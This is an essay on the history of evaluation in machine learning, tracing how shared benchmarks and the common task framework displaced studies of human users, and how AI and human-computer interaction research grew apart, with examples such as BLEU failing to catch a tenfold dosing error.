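# How benchmarks displaced studies of human users in machine learning, and the effect on AI safety research

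## What benchmarks measure and what studies with users measure

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds systems by fitting them to examples instead of programming them rule by rule. Its researchers compare systems mainly with benchmarks, which are shared tests with fixed problems and an agreed scoring method. Researchers who design equipment and software for people more often study the users as well. They have pilots, nurses or office workers use a system, and they record how well the work goes and what goes wrong.

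According to one account of this difference, benchmarks displaced studies of users in machine learning, and this has shaped AI safety research, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Judging that account requires more specific terms than "evaluation", which researchers use for benchmarks, studies of users, and several things in between.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of a task for the system to perform, a dataset of instances of that task, and a metric that turns the system's outputs into a number. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that the combination becomes a benchmark only once a community of researchers adopts it as a common way of comparing methods.

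GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, is a simple example of a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes its task as giving short answers to the problems and its metric as exact match, which means an answer counts only if it equals the stored one. A system that answers 900 out of 1,000 problems correctly scores 90%.

A machine-learning system could score highly on its training data by memorising it, so benchmark makers set aside a test dataset. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) explains that each item in a test dataset typically pairs an input with the output the makers want. In the strictest arrangement, which goes back to competitions that US defence funders began in the 1980s, the test answers stay hidden and a referee does the scoring. A leaderboard publicly ranks systems by their scores,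 and researchers call the top system "state of the art".

Static evaluation means testing a model on fixed inputs with no person using it. Its advantages are that every model gets the same items, anyone can repeat the test, and developers can rerun it after each change to a model. Most new tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots, still start from fixed material. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) used a language model to classify 14,767 papers that introduced or updated such tests. About 95% of the papers from 2026 relied on a fixed collection of items, tasks or starting states.

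Benchmarks with fixed tasks can still be interactive. The model received feedback that depended on its own actions in 28% of Wang's 2026 papers, up from under 10% two years earlier. In the benchmark Asuka-Bench, a coding system works on 50 fixed web-development tasks and revises its work after tests in a browser. This isn't strictly static evaluation, but no person uses the websites.

### Whether the score fits the name

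Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to measure qualities, such as personality, that they could not measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea's original form to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl in 1955 and gives two requirements for it. Scores on different tests of the same quality should rise and fall together, and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other qualities.

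Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and that fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. As an example of how a benchmark can fall short, they note that some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from an exam that pupils sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers, where language models have struggled.

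A benchmark with good construct validity still does not measure how a model affects its users. Even if GSM8K measured arithmetical reasoning perfectly, a school would need to test its pupils to find out whether those who practise with the model learn more arithmetic.

### Tests of what happens to people

A human-facing evaluation is any test that measures what people do, decide, learn or suffer when they use a system. A user study is a human-facing evaluation for which researchers recruit participants, whether in a laboratory, online or at work.

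In a usability test, researchers watch people attempt tasks with a product and look for where they get stuck. The textbook *Usability Testing for User-Centered Design* requires participants to represent the real users and to do tasks that those users really do. ISO (2018), the international standards body, describes usability as "an outcome of use", and on that view nobody can establish it by inspecting the product alone. The ISO wording reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Usability* ties it to particular users, goals and context, so software that is usable in an office can be unusable in an ambulance.

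A controlled experiment compares groups or conditions that differ, as far as possible, only in the system used. If one group works with an AI system and the other without it, the experiment is an uplift study. A field study follows people in their ordinary setting, which makes it more realistic but harder to control. Sometimes a field study is not feasible. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Translation Technologies for Emergency Response Communication* had potential users act out scripted scenarios, because the researchers judged that trying new translation tools in real emergencies would raise logistical and ethical problems.

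Two disciplines developed most of these methods. Human factors studies how people perform with machines and has roots in psychology and in military and industrial engineering. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has adopted a definition that gives the field two aims, human well-being and the performance of the whole system, including its people. Human-computer interaction (HCI), which developed largely apart from AI, designs and tests computer systems for the people who use them.

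### Labellers, raters and users

Nearly every evaluation involves people somewhere, which makes "human evaluation" a slippery phrase. People can have three quite different roles in it.

Labellers supply the right answers for a benchmark. For example, the translators who write its reference translations are labellers, and they finish their work before anyone tests a system on it.

A rater judges a system's outputs. In *Evaluating LingualAI*, Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) had bilingual clinicians rate recordings of scripted medical consultations without knowing whether a machine or a certified interpreter had translated them. The ratings are evidence about the translations, but not direct evidence of what a patient would have understood. Chatbot Arena is harder to classify, because visitors to the website type their own requests before comparing two models' answers and voting for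 the better one. But the votes still record only how visitors judged the answers, not what they did with them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists a mismatch with how people use AI among the limitations of such voting.

A study with users measures the results people get when they use a system. In *A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings*, Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues (2019) asked 12 French-speaking doctors to question two Arabic speakers through a translation tool and write down a diagnosis. The Arabic speakers were acting as patients, one with renal colic and one with cystitis. The doctors reached the correct diagnosis in all 24 sessions, although half of them felt constrained by the tool. The study was small, covered two common conditions and had no comparison group, so it shows that the tool can work but not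 how it compares with an interpreter.

Only studies of users in this last sense are human-facing. Wang found that the share of benchmark papers with human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7% between 2024 and 2026, while the share with a language model as judge rose from 25.8% to 40.3%. The first change is a decline in the use of human raters, not in studies of users.

A benchmark can be about human welfare and still involve no users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in 48,540 conversations for behaviour that experts consider good or bad for people, such as guiding a student's reasoning or doing the student's homework. A language model played the person and another model judged the transcripts. Human experts reviewed a sample, and their majority verdict matched the automated judge in 83% of cases. This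 agreement supports the automated judgments, but the scores are still a proxy, because the benchmark does not measure whether real teenagers fare better with the higher-scoring models.

### One prescription, tested both ways

Suppose a hospital wants a system that translates nurses' instructions for patients who speak no English. A typical instruction is to take one tablet in the morning and one in the evening.

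To build a benchmark, the developers collect 1,000 such instructions and pay professional translators for a reference translation of each. A program then computes how closely the system's wording resembles the reference. The test takes minutes, and a rival team can repeat it exactly.

In a user study, 100 nurses each explain a prescription to a patient through the system. A researcher then asks the nurse and the patient separately how many tablets the patient should take and when. The result is the share of pairs in which both answers match the prescription.

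The benchmark score and the result of a study with users can differ in either direction. A clumsy translation lowers the similarity score but may do no harm, because the patient can hold up two fingers to check the meaning and the nurse can nod to confirm it. A wrong number may barely lower the score but put the patient in danger. A patient can also misunderstand a translation that has no errors.

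The wrong number has a real counterpart. Li, Lester and colleagues (2022), in *PharmMT*, built a system that rewrites doctors' abbreviated prescriptions in plain English, and scored it with BLEU, a standard metric in machine translation. BLEU is based on the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and likewise for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of those four shares (the fourth root of their product), with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Li and colleagues compared two outputs with the reference "take 1 tablet by mouth every morning and every evening". One had "&" in place of "and". The other had "10 tablets" in place of "1 tablet". Counting the full stop as a word, the sums come out like this:

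| | "&" for "and" | "10 tablets" for "1 tablet" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Runs of two | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Runs of three | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Runs of four | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| METEOR | 0.91 | 0.98 |

A text that states a tenfold overdose gets the same BLEU score as one that uses a harmless abbreviation. METEOR, a metric that also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, gives the text with the overdose a higher score.

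A benchmark can detect a wrong dose if its metric compares the numbers in each output with those in the original prescription. Li and colleagues, who printed the example as a warning, added a step that makes this comparison and had pharmacists rate the outputs. A metric that uses only the text cannot measure what the patient does with a correct label.

Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, ran a study similar to the hospital example. They gave 121 Bengali- or Sylheti-speaking adults in London either a professional or a machine translation of a booklet about treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. Assessors who did not know which translation was which gave the professional version 73 out of 100 and the machine version 51, a failing score. The assessors counted 1 critical error in the professional translation and 11 in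 the machine translation, including a sentence that told patients to kill the cancer cells themselves. Yet 15% of those given the professional translation and 16% of those given the machine translation understood that the treatment prolongs life but does not cure the disease.

This result is not evidence that the errors were harmless. So few people understood either booklet that a difference had little room to appear, and the statistical uncertainty is wide enough to hide a large effect in either direction. The test of readers showed that a translation good enough to pass left most people uninformed, which the rating could not have revealed. In a second part of the study, 91 of the participants went through a simulated consultation with a doctor and an interpreter. With a consent form in both languages, 60% understood the aim of the treatment, compared with 35% with the usual English-only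 form.

### The gap between a model and a need

*Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) gives the most systematic account of how benchmarks and studies with users relate. It takes the term "socio-technical gap" from the HCI researcher Mark Ackerman, who used it for the difference between what people need in a given setting and what a technical system can do. Ackerman argued that this gap never closes entirely, because human activity is flexible and depends on context while computation is rigid. Liao and Xiao want model evaluation to measure the gap and help narrow it.

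Liao and Xiao sort evaluation methods by two kinds of realism: how closely the test resembles the situation of use, and how well it captures what people in that situation need. Their example is a model that summarises someone's messages so that the person can reply. The person needs a summary that covers the important points, is easy to follow and helps with writing the reply. A standard benchmark might compare the model's summaries of news articles with sentences written by journalists, which is unrealistic in both ways. Human raters can judge more qualities but usually know nothing about the situation. Studies in which real users do their real tasks are the most realistic and cost the most. Simulated users fall somewhere in between, and Liao and Xiao want researchers to check these simulations against data from real people.

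This is a position paper, and its ranking of methods rests on the authors' judgement, which they call coarse. They also acknowledge that realism can come at the expense of precise measurement and of results that carry over to other settings. A finding from one hospital ward, for example, may not hold in another. They consider tests that need few resources reasonable for early work on a new algorithm, but object when an organisation releases a model widely based on those tests alone.

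Liao and Xiao also consider the counter-argument that evaluation could aim at underlying abilities such as reasoning, as IQ tests do for people. They reply that educational researchers validate standardised tests by how well the results predict success in later life, and that models affect people differently from the way human intelligence does. This reply is partly persuasive, but it makes a benchmark's value an empirical question. If scores reliably predicted how users fare, researchers could rely on them and lose little.

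### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that benchmarks displaced studies of users, to the detriment of safety research, contains three separate questions, and the answers could differ.

Saying that benchmarks displaced studies with users implies that such studies once had a place in machine learning. A low share today would not show that they had declined without a count from earlier decades, and the count must exclude studies in which people only labelled data or rated outputs.

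Benchmarks may not be the reason machine learning has few studies with users. If AI and human-computer interaction (HCI) had already separated before shared benchmarks spread, or if studies with users were always too slow and expensive for most researchers, such studies may have been rare anyway. The order of events is relevant evidence, as is the experience of any field that adopted benchmarks and kept testing users.

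The shift to benchmarks may also have changed which safety problems researchers study. Researchers can use text alone to score whether a model refuses to help build a weapon, but they have to follow people over time to find out whether months of conversation with a chatbot leave them more isolated. If the need for a score influences which problems researchers choose, problems that can be scored from text should attract more work than their seriousness warrants. This is hard to test because researchers disagree about how serious each problem is.

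## Why AI and human-computer interaction grew apart

AI and HCI had separated well before shared benchmarks spread. *AI and HCI* (2009), by Jonathan Grudin, gives the fullest explanation. Grudin, an HCI researcher who spent much of his career in AI groups, found it puzzling that the two fields had so little contact even though both deal with computing and intelligent behaviour and count Allen Newell and Herbert Simon among their founders.

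Grudin's social history gives more weight to aims, sponsors and equipment than to ideas. He uses "HCI" mainly to mean the researchers around CHI, the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group SIGCHI. These researchers often work in the same university departments as AI researchers, which makes the lack of contact between the two groups harder to explain.

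### Rival minds and better tools

AI's founders wanted machines that could rival human intelligence, and many expected to have them soon. Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

HCI researchers of that period were improving screen layouts, command names and text editors. As Grudin points out, AI researchers who believed the forecasts had little use for such work, because they expected intelligent machines to solve any remaining interface problems soon. AI researchers showed the same attitude in the 1980s, when they announced that people would soon talk to computers in ordinary language, which would have made research on other ways of using a computer largely pointless.

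The training of AI's founders also contributed, since many were mathematicians or logicians who favoured problems such as proving theorems and playing chess. Judging whether a program has succeeded at these doesn't require a user, since a proof is either valid or not. John McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence", recalled in 1988, three decades later, that the goal had been "to get away from studying human behavior" and to treat the computer as a tool for solving certain classes of problems. He made an exception for Newell and Simon, but they studied human problem-solving largely to reproduce it in programs, rather than studying how people used programs.

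HCI came out of psychology. A central tenet is that designers cannot work out a complex interaction from formal rules and have to test it with people, preferably early and often.

The two fields also had different sponsors. Governments paid for most AI research and could wait years for results, although they sometimes lost patience. CHI drew many of its members and ideas from companies that sold products to a mass market and wanted quick returns.

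The cost of computers reinforced these differences. In a longer history, *A Moving Target* (2012), Grudin puts the price of the TX-2, an experimental machine at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, at around $10 million in 2012 dollars. AI researchers needed that much computing power, which became cheaper over time, while HCI researchers used cheap, common machines that became more powerful at the same low price. The two groups therefore worked on different computers for decades.

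The most direct reason that early AI researchers did so few studies with users is probably that only a few experts had access to the machines, and they were skilled enough not to press for easier interfaces. Military sponsors paid for the early machines without regard to cost. Grudin, citing the historians Norberg and O'Neill, reports that the sponsors judged the results by technical success alone.

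### Funding in alternation

Grudin also argues that AI and HCI competed for money and people, so each grew when the other was out of favour. His first example is from 1960, when early reasoning and translation programs had disappointed their backers. The managers of Lincoln Laboratory were looking for new uses for their computers and gave a graduate student, Ivan Sutherland, access to them. He built Sketchpad, a drawing program with the first graphical user interface, which let a person work with pictures on a screen instead of typing commands.

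The disappointment with AI did not last. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and the United States responded in part by funding computer science generously. Much of the money came through the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which the defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) set up in 1962. MIT's Project MAC received about $14 million in 1963 and more than $20 million a year by the late 1960s, in 2009 dollars.

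The first long "AI winter" began in the mid-1970s. The Lighthill report of 1973, commissioned by the British government, was so negative that public funding for AI in the UK almost vanished. ARPA ended its large speech-understanding programme in 1975. Over the next several years, IBM, Bell Laboratories, the computer maker Digital, the University of California San Diego and Britain's Medical Research Council all built influential HCI groups. SIGCHI formed in 1982, and more than 1,000 people attended the first CHI conference the following year.

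By then AI was recovering. Japan had announced its "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and Western governments responded with their own programmes. DARPA's spending on its Strategic Computing Initiative reached $400 million in 1988 (in 2009 dollars). American companies founded a research consortium, MCC, where Grudin once worked. MCC rejected some HCI proposals because they did not promise to raise productivity tenfold.

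DARPA had hoped for a self-driving land vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. It got none of them and cut its funding for AI. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from between 4,000 and 5,000 in 1986–88 to below 2,000 in 1991. Meanwhile, many computer science departments made HCI part of their core curriculum and hired people to teach it.

The alternation is less regular than this summary suggests, and Grudin's own histories include exceptions. Xerox founded its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the most famous of the laboratories associated with HCI, in 1970, when AI was still thriving. CHI grew quickly in the late 1980s, during the AI boom, because the success of the Macintosh had drawn computer scientists to graphical interfaces. During the AI winter of the 1990s, the US National Science Foundation moved much of its human interaction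 programme's budget to AI topics, so money went from the healthier field to the weaker one. Cheap personal computers explain the growth of HCI at least as well as AI's failures do. The MCC rejections show that the fields did compete for funds, but this mainly explains why they were on poor terms, not why they evaluated their systems differently.

### People who could refuse

HCI also separated from human factors, although both disciplines tested people. Grudin traces that split to "discretionary use", meaning use of a system by people who are free not to use it. An airline trains its reservation clerks and requires them to use its software, but a traveller booking a flight at home can give up and telephone instead.

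Researchers need different tests for trained office staff and for people choosing a home computer. If a company's staff take telephone orders all day, saving a few seconds per order is worth a lot, but detecting such a small difference requires a formal experiment with trained staff. Someone choosing a home computer reacts to the first few minutes of using it. Researchers can find out what puts these buyers off by watching a handful of them and asking them to think aloud. Human factors specialists mostly did the first kind of study, and CHI researchers mostly did the second.

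The Human Factors Society co-sponsored only the first CHI conference. CHI's distance from human factors was partly deliberate. Stuart Card, a psychologist at PARC who helped shape CHI, later recalled rewording the conference's call for papers in 1986 to emphasise computer science, because he feared that CHI "would just become human factors again".

The split between human factors and HCI left AI without a natural partner for studying users. The typical user of an expensive AI system was a trained employee or soldier who had to use it, and studying such people was a job for human factors specialists. The HCI researchers who worked near the AI laboratory were interested in people who could choose whether to use a computer.

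A field can come to run fewer controlled experiments with users for reasons other than shared test sets, as HCI did. The early CHI researchers were mostly experimental psychologists who hoped to build a theory of interaction from formal experiments. Graphical interfaces made this impractical, because colour, icons, menus and windows could be combined in too many ways to test formally. According to Grudin, researchers turned from rigorous experiments to quicker, less precise methods of assessment.

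### Where the fields met

An early exception, and the most influential, was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became the first director of IPTO and so one of AI's most important patrons. His earlier essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work.

Licklider based part of this proposal on an informal study of one user, himself. In 1957 he tried to record what he did during his working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, for example by looking things up or plotting graphs. He once spent several hours on calculations to put six speech experiments into comparable form, and then saw what he needed to know in seconds. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, but he had started from a person's work and asked what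 a computer should do to help, as HCI researchers later did.

Licklider conceded to AI enthusiasts that machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things, but he was interested in the time before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider wrote that this left about five years to develop a partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

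Licklider saw cost as the obstacle, since a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while it waited for one person. The remedy was time-sharing, in which many people use one machine at once. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, writes that Licklider made time-sharing a priority when he set the agenda of IPTO, a new office that ARPA had founded as a step towards a flexible system of military command and control. IPTO's money also established AI as an academic field, but most of the AI researchers it supported were more confident than Licklider that machines would soon manage on their own. Licklider cared about users, but his sponsorship was evidently not enough to make these researchers study them.

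A second exception was GUS, a program that conversed with a person in English. In 1977 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a study of it by a group that included Terry Winograd, then known for his work on language in AI, and the psychologist Donald Norman, later a leading figure in HCI. Grudin calls it an elegant empirical study that identified usability problems and showed how hard the task was. The collaboration then broke up, and Grudin suggests that the study may have added to the pessimism about AI.

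In the 1980s the US and British governments paid for far more work of this kind. They were major sponsors of AI research and the main customers for AI products, but hardly anyone used the products by choice. To increase use, the governments funded human factors research on speech systems and on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The researchers typically trained people to use a system, ran controlled experiments and used statistics to find small effects.

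These efforts largely failed to win users over. As late as 2003, the AI researcher Kenneth Forbus said that military users generally refused outright to accept any system that required speech recognition.

Human factors specialists were well represented at the first Intelligent User Interfaces conference in 1993, which Grudin attributes to government funding. When the conference resumed in 1997, it had moved away from human factors and towards AI. It had not moved towards CHI, although SIGCHI co-sponsored it.

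This episode is the best candidate in the early history for a time when AI had user studies and then lost them. Benchmarks could explain the loss, because DARPA had begun to run scored competitions by then, but the timing fits a loss of funding equally well. Governments had paid for the human factors work to persuade their own employees to accept unpopular products, and they had less reason to continue after the AI boom collapsed.

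### Two researchers who worked on both sides

Winograd himself moved from AI to HCI. For his doctorate at MIT, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that users could converse with about a simulated world of coloured blocks. It moved the blocks on request and asked for clarification when a sentence was unclear. By the 1980s he had become a critic of AI, and he later led Stanford's HCI group.

In *Shifting viewpoints*, Winograd (2006) argues that the contrast between AI and HCI hides a deeper one between "rationalistic" and "design" orientations, both of which have followers in each field. *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* (2011), a summary of the essay, says that rationalistic researchers model people as thinking machines, while design-oriented researchers study the interaction between people and their surroundings.

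HCI has a clear example of rationalistic work. In the early 1980s Card, Newell and Thomas Moran published a model that uses the keystrokes a task requires to predict how long an expert will take to complete it. People can apply the model without watching anyone work. If Winograd is right, handing a system to HCI researchers would not guarantee that anyone observed it in real use.

McCarthy had already replied to an earlier version of the argument, which Winograd had made in a book with Fernando Flores. In *Winograd's vagueness*, McCarthy (1986) complains that Winograd and Flores never properly set out their case against the rationalistic approach. He grants that some of their examples were a problem for existing formal methods in AI, but his solution was a more elaborate form of logic, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. Winograd instead took the limits of formal rules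 as a reason to study people and their circumstances.

Henry Lieberman, who ran a software research group at the MIT Media Lab and published in both AI and HCI, thought the opposition between the two fields was exaggerated. In his 2009 opinion piece, *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, he blamed two prejudices: HCI researchers considered AI unreliable, and AI researchers considered interfaces cosmetic.

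The two prejudices reinforced each other. AI researchers who cared mainly about a learning algorithm rushed its interface. The system then did badly when people tried it, and users and sponsors concluded that the AI was no good. Lieberman describes several projects that escaped this cycle, including CALO, an automated office assistant. Users of these systems were confused at first, but the systems became much easier to use after the developers added explanations and feedback and set clearer expectations.

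Lieberman also explains why AI researchers might reasonably distrust ordinary usability tests. A program that learns from its user may help little in the first hour but a great deal after a month, so a short comparison with conventional software will understate its value. If the program adapts to each person, participants are no longer testing the same system. It may also do something that no conventional program attempts, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Lieberman thinks these problems can be solved and recommends studies that follow users over a longer period. Such studies are slower than the tests they replace, though, which made it hardest to test the systems that most needed testing with people.

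### Why benchmarks cannot be the first cause

McCarthy and his colleagues turned away from studying human behaviour in the 1950s, and most of the other causes that Grudin describes were present by the 1970s. DARPA began using scored competitions only in the 1980s. Benchmarks therefore cannot have started the separation between AI and human-computer interaction, and Grudin does not list them among its causes.

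To the extent that benchmarks replaced anything in mainstream AI, they mostly replaced researchers' demonstrations of their own programs, not studies of users. In a history of AI, Newell (1983) describes the field's distinctive method as using programs as experiments. Researchers wrote a program that embodied an idea about intelligence and observed what the program could do. This method requires neither a user nor a shared test.

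A weaker version of the displacement claim could still be true, in which benchmarks pushed out the human factors work of the 1980s or kept AI and HCI apart after the original reasons had faded. We can't tell from Grudin's history whether either happened, because he wrote from the HCI side, partly from memory, and did not count studies with users in any decade. Much of the AI he describes also relied on hand-written rules and logic. Machine learning, which later became the dominant approach, developed in a field that already had little to do with HCI.

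### The convergence that Grudin expected

In 2009 Grudin thought the separation was ending and called greater interaction between the fields "all but inevitable", mainly because of the price of computing. Machine learning now ran on ordinary personal computers, so AI researchers were building things for the kind of user that CHI studied, and HCI researchers could afford to use AI techniques. He had already helped to organise a workshop at the 2008 CHI conference. *Usable Artificial Intelligence* (Spaulding, Jameson and colleagues, 2008) describes the workshop as an attempt to examine the gap and make AI systems more usable.

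Progress was slow at first, and in 2012 Grudin still placed the Intelligent User Interfaces conferences outside mainstream HCI. But Farooq and Grudin (2017) later wrote in *Human-Computer Integration* that the era of interaction was giving way to one of partnership between people and partly autonomous software, an idea close to Licklider's.

On the HCI side, the forecast has largely come true. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) builds on four decades of interface design advice and treats guidelines for systems that contain AI as a separate category. Winograd, by then retired, told The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, that AI was now central to work on human-computer interaction. This fits the pattern in Grudin's history. CHI researchers had largely ignored graphical interfaces, then laboratory curiosities, until the public started buying them, and they did the same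 with AI.

There is less sign of movement from the AI side. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021), written by HCI specialists, compares AI development with the early personal computer industry, whose engineers at first ignored the needs of ordinary users. It describes AI development as still mainly "technology-centered" and the promotion of a human-centred alternative as "still in its infancy". These specialists were campaigning for that alternative, so they had a reason to stress how much remained to be done. But Winograd gave a similar account in an interview with The Outline. He said designers had come to accept that they must learn by testing with real users, and that this had happened "on a separate path from AI".

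These judgements come from people with long experience, nearly all of them in HCI, rather than from counts of published studies. They suggest that HCI researchers took up AI as a subject far more than AI researchers took up testing with users. Grudin's forecast relied on cheaper machines, which removed one practical obstacle to such testing but gave AI researchers no new reason to do it. By 2009, those researchers had a well-established way of comparing systems without users.

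## How shared tests with a single score came to organise machine learning

In the 1980s, DARPA's programme managers lacked the technical knowledge to judge the AI research they funded, according to a DARPA-commissioned history cited in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024). Researchers kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of a manager. So the managers took a confident talk that held the audience's attention as a sign of good work.

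Funding without measurement went back to the 1960s. Licklider's motto as a funder was "Fund people, not projects!", and for decades a few leading laboratories received two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. No one was required to find out whether soldiers did better with the results. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who pioneered expert systems, recalled that he and his colleagues knew almost nothing about the military. DARPA's staff thought so little of the researchers' explanations of their work's military value that they wrote their own, which the researchers never saw.

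### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, had attacked this kind of research long before. In 1966 a committee he chaired wrote a polite but pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academies. Three years later he wrote a much ruder letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, comparing the field's appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline".

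Pierce's insults reflected an objection to the researchers' method. He wrote that their work "has been an experience, not an experiment". He thought they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from the failure.

Pierce's criticism hurt research funding for years. After ARPA ended its speech-understanding programme in 1975, US agencies paid for almost no research on speech recognition or machine translation until 1986. By then some AI researchers also wanted stricter tests. In his 1984 presidential address to the main American AI association, McCarthy pleaded for more rigorous evaluation.

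### How the common task framework worked

In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a way of funding speech recognition that would immediately show the agency what it was getting for its money. Charles Wayne, who had recently arrived from the National Security Agency, took up the idea and organised the first competition. The method's official name was the common task framework, but participants who disliked it called the competitions "bake-offs".

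DARPA chose the problem and divided it into tasks small enough to attain and measure. In speech recognition, the task was to transcribe recordings. The teams developed their systems on shared data and then ran them on recordings they had not heard before. A neutral agency, the government standards body now called NIST, scored each system by comparing its output with the correct transcript. Company laboratories could compete alongside universities. According to Koch and Peterson, the winner got the grant, but every team had to disclose its methods so the others could learn from them.

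These rules addressed each of Pierce's objections. A system that worked only on rehearsed examples would do badly on new recordings, and a charming presenter could not influence the score. Because the teams disclosed their methods, the whole field could learn from a failure.

The framework relied on labellers to prepare the correct transcripts, but it did not involve anyone who needed a transcript for their work. Users' interests influenced the contests only through DARPA's choice of task, and after that a team could win every contest without meeting a user.

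Many speech researchers resented the new system at first. The linguist Mark Liberman, formerly of Bell Laboratories, remembers a colleague comparing it to being back in first grade. But the shared data and comparisons were so useful that some groups took part without funding. Researchers who had objected to two official tests a year began scoring their own systems every hour.

Hourly scoring may have contributed more to the later neglect of users than the official contests did. It let researchers make a small change, see whether the score rose, and keep or drop the change. A study with recruited participants can't fit into that routine, however useful its results.

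### The contests of 1987 and 1988

Two systems took part in the first contest, in 1987. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University entered one that relied on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model. This kind of model uses recordings to estimate how likely each speech sound is to follow another, and how likely each sound is to produce a given stretch of audio. It then picks the most probable sequence of words.

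Koch and Peterson report that BBN's model won narrowly, to everyone's surprise, and that after five more teams joined in 1988, the statistical approach decisively beat the rule-based one. They give no scores for either year, and one of their interviewees, John Makhoul, helped build the winning system, so their account is better evidence of how the participants understood the result than of how large the difference was.

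The result had consequences well beyond speech. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, and Makhoul recalled that linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering". After years of unresolved argument over whether machines needed explicit rules of language, two contests persuaded many researchers that the rules were unnecessary. Statistical models could also improve as computers became faster and recordings more plentiful, while rule-based systems needed experts to write each new rule by hand.

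The participants knew that word accuracy was a crude measure, because it ignores a word's meaning and its importance to the sentence. The standard calculation divides the number of wrong, missing and extra words by the number of words spoken. Like BLEU, it can penalise a harmless error as much as a dangerous one, since leaving out "the" counts as much as leaving out "not".

Word accuracy also leaves out what happens after the transcript appears, such as how long a typist needs to correct it or whether a pilot can use the system in a noisy cockpit. DARPA could see the scores rise from year to year, but even though the scores were correct, it could not have learned from them that military users were still refusing speech systems in 2003.

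### From speech to text and images

DARPA did not invent the benchmark. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt dates the first ones to the late 1950s and places them in pattern recognition, the study of how to sort signals such as images into categories. They largely fell out of use in the 1970s. Langley (1986) recalls in *On Machine Learning* that pattern recognition had by then separated from AI and taken most research on learning with it. The early benchmarks therefore had little to do with the AI laboratories that grew apart from human-computer interaction.

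The method spread quickly after the speech contests. In text retrieval, researchers gave systems the same documents and search requests, and scored each system on how well it found the relevant documents. Some also ran experiments in which people did the searching, so a field could adopt shared tests without giving up studies of users.

In the early 1990s, researchers at Bell Laboratories turned a NIST collection of handwritten digits into MNIST, a public benchmark for computer vision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, which makes it too easy to be of much use. The paper also describes how benchmarks grew from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating models and coordinating research.

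Machine learning had its own shared tests in the UCI repository, a collection of datasets named after the University of California, Irvine. The datasets covered subjects as different as credit applications and DNA. Anyone could download one and compare two algorithms on it, so researchers no longer needed a sponsor or a referee.

Conferences then began to run competitions without DARPA or NIST, and companies such as Netflix and Yelp sponsored some of them. Ken Church, who once directed language research at the Chinese technology company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". The original framework kept the scorer separate from the competitors, but developers now often choose which results to publicise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks developers highlight work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices"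 for positioning a product in the market.

### ImageNet and the case for benchmarks

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. It contained about 1.3 million images at the time of the 2012 competition that made it famous. Its makers could afford so many labels only because they hired large numbers of people online at very low rates. In the competition, a program called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'.

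AlexNet was a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units whose connections change during training. Its design was close to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, and differed mainly in size. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, while AlexNet had eight hidden layers and 60 million parameters. Graphics chips made for video games provided the computing power to train it. Neural networks had been out of fashion for years, but sceptics could not easily dismiss AlexNet's result in the competition.

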